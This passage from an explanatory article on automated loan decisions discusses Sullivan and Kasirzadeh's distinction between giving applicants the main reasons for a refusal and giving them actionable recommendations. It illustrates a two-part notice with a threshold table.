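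Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also consider two simpler objections. The first is that advice already gives some understanding, because it is itself a counterfactual. They answer that knowing one remote way to change a decision is different from knowing what mainly produced it. The second is that people want advice and should get it. They don't oppose giving advice, provided that the lender always explains the main reasons for the decision as well and calls the advice a recommendation, not an explanation.

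### Separate explanations for contesting and acting

A lender that gave both would not have to decide which of them matters more. For the loan applicant, a two-part notice might contain the following, with all applicants as the comparison group:

| Threshold | Reasons and recorded data, for contesting | Recommendation, for acting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Account history (3 years), then card use (50% of the limit); income and late payments (2) counted less | Clear your cards. This works if your income does not fall and you make no further late payments. |
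| 10 | The same | Clear your cards and raise your monthly income by 2,000. |
| 11 | The same | No change you can make before next month would lead to approval. |

The reasons for a refusal don't depend on what the applicant can do, so a lender should not leave immutable features out of them. It should print the recorded values, because an applicant can spot an error in "3 years" more easily than in "length of account history". The recommendation should contain only changes the applicant can make, with the size of each change and the conditions under which it works.

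The reasons and the recommendation also need different methods. A lender can produce the reasons with an importance score and a comparison group chosen in advance. To make the recommendation, it needs to search the action set, and it can honestly tell an applicant that no change would work only if it has checked the whole set.

People may still treat the reasons as advice. In the internship experiments, participants given reason codes used them to plan. An applicant who sees account history at the top of a list may wait years for a longer history when paying off their credit cards would be enough for approval. Clear labels might prevent this, but a lender would have to test them on applicants. The test should measure whether people choose a plan that works, find errors in their files and recognise grounds for a challenge.
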